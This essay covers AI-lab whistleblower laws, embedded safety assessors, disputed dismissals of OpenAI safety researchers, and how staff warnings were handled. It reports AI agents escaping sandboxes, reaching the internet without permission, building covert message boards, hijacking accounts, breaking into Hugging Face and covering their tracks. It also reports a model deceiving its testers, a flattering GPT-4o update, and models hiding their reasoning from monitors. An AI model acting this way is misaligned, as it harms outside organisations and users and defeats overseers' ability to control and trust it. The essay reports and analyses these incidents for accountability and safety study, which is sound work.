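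The Hugging Face break-in may not count as a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during their hacks that summer. That might be enough to qualify, but a company's lawyers could probably make a reasonable case either way.

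### Whom California protects

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report to certain people. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues authorized to investigate. Newspapers and outside safety groups are not on the list. The employee also needs "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, a stricter test than good faith, which is enough for using the anonymous channel.

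These protections apply only to "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that nobody is reading the logs may not either. The narrow definition also makes it harder to stay anonymous. If a dozen people work on a model's safety tests, a detailed report about those tests can easily reveal who wrote it.

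Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, because a covered employee can sue and recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report violations of the law to the government or to a supervisor. But neither law does much for an employee who does not work on risk and is worried about something dangerous but legal.

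### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment brought it closer to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
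|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Normally over 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large developers | Not required | Not required |

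New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the act is weaker on employee protections. The final version omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An employee who thinks the company has concealed an incident would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. IRMI explains that members of the public will also be able to report incidents to the state, so an employee could presumably do the same. Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

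In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The code's safety and security chapter gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

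The code is vaguer about employees. It gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that staff use, and no retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks. A company could learn more from the surveys than from counting reports, because few complaints can be a bad sign, as they were in Bulgaria.

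The European Commission's AI Office also opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it to anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions, in any official EU language. Unlike California's internal channel, it bypasses the company. EU whistleblower protection has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and it extends to contractors and job applicants. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels but would probably have to rely on American law for protection if the company fired them for it.

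### What the companies promise

The five companies describe their procedures in different kinds of documents. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after reports that it had pressed departing employees to sign restrictive agreements. Anthropic covers the subject in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees at Google DeepMind and Meta have to combine a safety framework with the parent company's general code of conduct. xAI covers the subject in a short passage of its Risk Management Framework. The table describes the versions in force in 2025.

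| Company | Who receives a concern | Who decides about a model's risks | Route to the board | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, personnel or legal staff, or an anonymous hotline | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions | No retaliation, and staff may go to regulators |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if the employee wishes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer updates the board on serious cases, and complaints about the officer go to a director | No retaliation |
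| Google DeepMind | Google's managers, personnel staff, ethics office or helpline | Internal safety and compliance councils | Not described in the safety framework | No retaliation |
| Meta | Managers, personnel or legal staff, or an anonymous line | Senior leaders, after an internal review | Not described in the safety framework | No retaliation |
| xAI | Not described | Not clearly described | Not described | Protection for taking imminent threats to government agencies |

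Anthropic's arrangement avoids the problem that ruined the Chinese disease network, because an employee who distrusts the Responsible Scaling Officer can report to someone else. But the arrangement covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it's unclear whether an employee could use it to report that the policy is too weak.

At Google and Meta, a concern about a dangerous model may enter the same system as a complaint about an expense claim. This could work well if someone sorts the reports properly, and people can use a general helpline without being marked as safety critics. The public documents do not explain how a concern gets from the helpline to the council or senior leader who decides whether to release a model.

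None of the five companies seems to publish how many safety concerns its employees raise, how long it takes to answer them, or how often a concern changes a decision. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees send to the state, with identifying details removed. The summary won't include concerns raised only inside a company.

### Outside assessors with desks inside

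In 2025 outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given evaluators early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. An embedded assessor can also examine how the company does its own testing, and most of the bad news in the Hugging Face case was about that testing.

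Anthropic was the first developer to announce that outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, it said it would give this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR had some reason to want more access. In a review that same month, it called Anthropic's risk report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

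OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on seven principles that OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before they publish. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

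Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the terms. For six weeks from early December, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They will also see many transcripts of earlier training and testing.

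OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or straight to the committee if it thinks that is necessary. The committee also receives the full, unredacted report, so directors will see the findings even if executives would rather they didn't.

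The public will see much less. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because OpenAI blamed such a model for most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Transluce found signs of similar behavior in an internal-only model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

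Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Unlike a pre-release test, the project covers training and internal use. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which should make it harder for anyone to present a narrow assessment as proof that the models are safe.

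These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his pledge. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but says that OpenAI may be retreating from the September commitment. OpenAI could reasonably answer that six weeks is sensible for a first attempt. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final.

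The assessors also cannot replace a channel for employees. They investigate particular questions about models, and an employee's worry about a rushed release date may fall outside those questions. But assessors can work out what to look for much faster if employees talk to them freely, so it is important that those conversations are safe.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information," but did not identify the information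 or the organization.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that on his last call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

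Wang's case seems to be different. She said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on October 8, says the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. It also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. If this is accurate, OpenAI dismissed her partly for an error she had promptly reported. Aviation's immunity rule is supposed to encourage that kind of reporting.

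OpenAI disputes the researchers' version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. METR declined to comment.

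More details appeared in a letter twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on October 29. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly searched the researchers' own phones and learned that Signal was automatically deleting their messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Someone leaking secrets might well use disappearing messages, but so do many people who prefer not to keep old chats. The setting also destroyed any evidence the messages might have provided for either side.

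OpenAI had let researchers from Redwood and METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident, so Redwood may have been allowed to know some of what OpenAI employees discussed with it. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with executives and board members, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

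Much of the disagreement is about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went. Both could be true if the general rule on confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an auditor the company had invited in.

SB 53 might not have protected the researchers for what OpenAI reportedly accused them of. They were probably covered employees, since their jobs involved assessing risk. But METR and Redwood are not among the law's permitted recipients, and day-to-day discussion of an investigation is not necessarily a report of a specific danger or a violation. If they also raised qualifying concerns with their managers, the law could protect those reports, and OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed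 the researchers anyway.

By the end of October, OpenAI had not disclosed what information the researchers supposedly shared, or with whom. The House Democrats asked for both details, and also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. It would be at least as useful to know whether other employees handled information in the same way and kept their jobs. OpenAI's stated reason would look like a pretext if several had, but would be much more convincing if the company had treated everyone alike, including people who never criticized it.

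Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three employees, a researcher who cannot tell which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will probably avoid many harmless ones. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The protocols that OpenAI published in November for its embedded assessors include a section on discussions with employees. Whether employees trust it will probably depend on what happens to the first person who tells an assessor something the company would rather keep quiet.

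## Warnings inside AI labs and what leadership did with them

Staff at AI labs have been raising safety concerns for years. In the cases public by late 2026, leaders acted on a few warnings and overruled others, and some warnings were lost. Most of these cases come from OpenAI. A New York Times report of September 29, 2026 found that OpenAI's models accounted for the largest number of known cases of worrying behavior, including about a dozen in which they broke into or tried to break into other organizations' systems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) retells the report at length in Chinese. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, but outsiders know much less about what their staff said beforehand.

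### OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had at least four chances to react before its agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026. The table also includes the July 19 alert, after which OpenAI began stopping the tests.

| When | Sign of trouble | Who noticed | How far it went | What happened next | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Too little monitoring of new models during tests | Two employees | Top executives | Testing went ahead without extra precautions | Overruled |
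| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident | No known response | Lost |
| June 27 | Agents moving through the research network | A monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff | The test continued | Overruled |
| July 5 | Agents with administrator control of an internal server | Monitoring systems, then responders | Leaders of incident response | Staff repaired the server, and tests resumed on July 7 | Acted on in part |
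| July 19 | Unusual activity involving credentials | A monitoring tool, then responders | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 | OpenAI began stopping the tests | Acted on too late |

The two employees' emails reached more senior people than the other warnings did. New York Times reporters Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, whose story ran in Business Standard, saw the emails. The employees said OpenAI needed better monitoring to judge how sophisticated the models were and to keep them secure. Other staff had been raising similar concerns for months, and some asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security had flaws. The two employees said the company either dismissed such questions or acted too slowly.

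OpenAI has provided the best evidence that the employees had pointed to a real gap and that filling it would probably have helped. In its technical report on the incident, the company wrote that it had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but mostly when staff used the models for coding, and much less in research. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring, and it estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

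The executives had a legitimate reason to want the models released on time, since OpenAI has competitors. But OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the break-in, so watching that model more closely or testing it more slowly would not necessarily have delayed any product.

Nobody has published the emails in full, so outsiders can't tell how specific they were. That matters because an executive can turn down a general request for more monitoring much more easily than a request to stop a particular test. The Times did not name the executives who replied. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, does not seem to have disputed that the exchange took place. He said the company was improving its security as its models became more capable, recognized that it had to move faster, and had slowed some development work.

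### How the signs of May and June went nowhere

On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission and were using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The internal team's sighting was around that time.

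OpenAI does not identify this team or explain whom it told, so the warning could have stopped in several places. A manager may have dropped it, or the team may not have considered it worth passing on. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because AI researchers see models cheat on their tasks all the time. A team that found a model looking up the answer online instead of working it out might have treated this as a familiar nuisance and corrected the task. OpenAI similarly says that such behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. NASA's launch criteria had a comparable gap, since they did not include the temperature of the O-rings.

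Cheating was also getting worse, which a team looking at one example could not have known. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of the training run that contributed to the research model. The more complex kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools provided, had become more common as training went on. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had also become more common. OpenAI found these trends only when it went back through the records after the break-in.

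The alert of June 27 was harder to miss, because responders recognized both the message board and the movement through the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff advised letting the test continue, but the purpose of the test may have contributed. A company that asks its models to hack something expects to see hacking, so the responders had an innocent explanation for activity that would have seemed more alarming elsewhere.

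This warning counts as overruled because it reached people who could at least have recommended stopping. However, the staff on duty that day made the decision, and executives may never have heard about the warning, in which case it was lost from their point of view.

On July 5 responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and reported it to the software's maker on July 6. This was a fast and competent response to a security breach, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which other responders had identified eight days earlier. The repair erased the board by chance, and nobody dealt with the agents' tendency to build one. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 the agents had a new message board and access to the internet.

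The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. According to a Reuters timeline in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI employees found clues in their own logs over the following weekend, after Hugging Face had brought in the FBI.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. All the signs in the table from before the break-in fall outside those dates. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed the agents' activity told Reuters that in May the agents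 had hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face itself for weaknesses. This suggests that the late-May sighting was a bigger warning than the team that made it could have realized, but it does not help establish who at OpenAI knew.

### OpenAI's plan to centralize incident response

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It plans to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will list the behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized communication between agents, and how severe each one is. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

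OpenAI was already running part of the new system when it published the plan in August. Automated monitors of the models' reasoning now notify security and research staff, ideally within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever triggered it.

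This last rule is probably the most valuable part of the plan because OpenAI's responders now have to prove that an alert is harmless, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle would fail. The responders had already confirmed on June 27 that the agents' activity was real. If the rule had existed then and the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

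The rule will also stop many harmless tests, because someone woken at three in the morning will struggle to find conclusive proof in half an hour. If this happens often enough, staff will be under pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe, much as Credit Suisse's staff raised the limits that Archegos kept exceeding.

The plan would have helped more with the warnings of May, June and July than with the two employees' emails, which executives had already read and rejected. To help with emails like those, it would have to let someone else pause a test over the executives' objections. OpenAI's board committee oversees the company's safety practices, but the plan does not describe a way for an employee's rejected warning to reach the committee.

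The improvements did not work immediately either. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. 凤凰网 reports that a review then found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had noticed at the time.

### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed bad ideas. In a public post a week later about what it had missed, OpenAI said that before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

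The testers' unease reached the people deciding on the release, who overruled it because the new version had scored well on the company's standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after releasing it.

The numbers were accurate, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. People often enjoy being flattered, so a trial that rewarded popularity would favor a flattering model. The testers had not clearly identified the problem either, and talked mostly about a change in tone and style. Like Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, they had a justified worry but could not quantify it.

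OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them. It would be unreasonable to let any tester who dislikes a model's tone block its release, since testers will nearly always find something to dislike. OpenAI changed its rules afterward, saying that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

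### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees discussed the account. Some thought the messages could point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account instead. On February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

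This warning was also overruled, although OpenAI responded in part by banning the account. The company said that it contacted the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that the account had not met this standard. It also worried that reporting users too readily could harm innocent people.

These reasons are serious, because hardly any of the many people who write about violence go on to attack anyone. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 flagged users were planning an attack, reporting every flagged user would send the police to 9,999 others for each one who was. But employees who had read the messages had more information than the flag alone, and they had picked out this account as unusual.

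The police could also have combined a report with what they already knew. Officers had previously visited the family's home over mental health concerns, which OpenAI had no way of knowing. A leader who judges a warning only on its own will sometimes withhold information that someone else could have made sense of. It is impossible to say whether the police would have prevented the attack eight months later.

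After the attack, OpenAI loosened its standard for contacting the police and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also found that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, so the ban its leaders had relied on was weaker than it appeared.

### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

In each case so far, the news stopped with staff or executives. OpenAI's board, which was supposed to supervise those executives, seems to have missed much more. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.

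Two other episodes are more troubling than ChatGPT's release, which was not a warning and which OpenAI's executives did not expect to be such a success. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that, at a meeting in late 2022, Altman told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The independent directors learned about the test from an employee who stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

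The directors therefore learned of the India test by chance from an employee rather than through official channels. The employee had to know that the approval was missing, realize that the directors did not know, and run into one of them. Without that encounter, the directors would have left a six-hour meeting believing they were up to date.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, they did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no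 customer data and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he said the dismissal was politically motivated. The company disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with a break-in, and told the board about it, before he joined. News of the break-in and his memo both reached the board. It is unclear whether the directors rejected his warning or asked for changes that nobody has made public.

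In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm's review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about the safety of the company's products, so the episode is a poor example of a board acting on a safety warning. But it raises doubt about how much a better-informed board could have done, since the directors used their strongest power and could not keep Altman out.

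### Warnings that changed a decision

OpenAI's leaders acted on several warnings in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August after finding safety risks in its forthcoming model, Astra. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a model got past new safeguards and onto the internet, and began a general review of its models' behavior.

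A few days later OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The researchers raised their concerns, and the company decided that the model did not meet its safety standards.

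The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In both cases testers disliked how a model behaved, but this time the company abandoned the release. The researchers did have stronger evidence, since a record of a model deceiving its testers is much harder to dismiss than a feeling about its tone. Abandoning GPT-6.1 was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before.

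All these decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when reporters and lawmakers were watching the company closely. The news about GPT-6.1 came out within about a day of the Times report on the ignored emails. OpenAI's leaders may have begun to hear more warnings, or they may have become more afraid to ignore the kind they were already hearing. The difference is important because a working procedure can outlast the fear of bad publicity.

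*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a smaller example at Anthropic. A spokesperson said the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow time for more security work. The company did not say who had asked for the delay or how long it lasted. If staff prompted it, their warning led to action before anything went wrong, as a reporting system is meant to ensure, but such a case gives outsiders very little to examine.

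Some outside warnings also got through eventually, but only because the people who sent them persisted. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. According to 凤凰网, Dane Stuckey, the security chief, responded in a shared channel that it was sad how far the researchers had gone to prove their point. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Their report sat in the official system until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who reacted promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

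OpenAI acted on both reports, but Hacktron first had to put up with an insult, and Wardle needed friends inside the company. Counting only outcomes would class both reports as successes and miss these obstacles. Someone more easily offended or with fewer contacts might have given up, and reading about how OpenAI treated Hacktron and Wardle may discourage the next person who finds a flaw from reporting it.

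### Staff who say their leaders are out of touch

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that by the fall of 2026, many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

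Executives described as "out of touch" may not know what their researchers see every day, such as models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, warnings are being lost or softened before they reach executives, and better reports would help. Or executives may know all this and judge the risk differently, in which case they are overruling their staff.

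The executives' public statements fit the second explanation better. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Both had evidently heard the general warning, but they may have missed the details, just as Mao knew that the harvest figures were inflated but not by how much.

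Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Its first point is a good answer to employees who would simply keep the strongest models in-house, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal. Neither company answered the complaint that its executives were out of touch.

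Other employees left. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to Coxon's decision, even though a rival's agents had carried it out. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. The two seem to have disagreed more about whether to stay and work on the danger than about the danger itself.

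David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and told NPR that the company's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's testimony deserves particular attention because the job involved turning other people's findings into an official account, as the compilers of svodki did. But the charge is too broad to be sorted with the others, since it doesn't identify a particular warning or the person who ignored it.

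### Which warnings become public

Leaks and resignations give a distorted picture of how often leaders listen. An employee whose concern leads to a fix has little reason to call a reporter or quit, and an editor probably wouldn't run the story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's leaders receive 100 serious warnings in a year and act on 80 of them. If half the rejected warnings and 5 percent of the others become public, the public learns of 10 rejected warnings and 4 that leaders acted on. The lab would appear to reject 71 percent of its warnings when it rejects 20 percent.

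The companies' announcements bias the record in the other direction. OpenAI had good reason to publicize a canceled release while reporters were asking about ignored emails, and a company can describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision. Outsiders have no full list of the warnings OpenAI or Anthropic received, so they can't calculate what share leadership acted on. The known cases can still show how a warning fails, because the date of an alert or the wording of a reply doesn't depend on how many other warnings succeeded.

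Lost warnings are the hardest to find because a team that mentions an odd message to a colleague may never learn that it mattered. Someone whose email an executive rejects knows what happened and can tell a reporter. The late-May sighting of the message board became public only because the break-in led OpenAI to search its records. If the July 5 repairs had held, OpenAI would have had little reason to ask who had seen the board in May.

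## Condensing thousands of incident signals into a report

OpenAI had only a handful of warning signs to interpret before the Hugging Face break-in, but by that fall there were far too many. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, created message boards, escaped sandboxes and hijacked websites. No chief executive can read tens of thousands of incident reports, so somebody has to pick out the few that matter and summarize the rest in a paragraph or two.

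### What a raw count leaves out

A total in the tens of thousands could mean that a company is losing control of its models or that it runs a lot of tests. Some of the episodes came from stress tests, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and others happened in the real world. The total included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, according to Mills, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents.

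Suppose a lab records 200 incidents in 10,000 test runs in March and 300 incidents in 30,000 runs in April. A leader who sees only the totals will think the problem grew by half, but the rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent.

A rate can also mislead if the mix of tests changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of ordinary runs and 10 percent of stress tests. If the lab raises the share of stress tests from 1 to 5 percent of all runs, the overall rate triples, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The extra safety work makes the lab look worse even though the model hasn't changed.

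Published figures are hard to interpret without the test conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs, but Anthropic emphasized that the task in those runs could not be solved any other way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Neither percentage is a good guide to how often either model would misbehave for customers.

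Dividing the number of incidents by too large a total can make a problem look negligible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It found four, or one in 120 million. Anthropic doesn't present this as a rate, but a hurried compiler might, even though the search deliberately included many records from work that had nothing to do with hacking. An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The most informative denominator would be the number of times a model had a real opportunity to do harm, but that is much harder to count.

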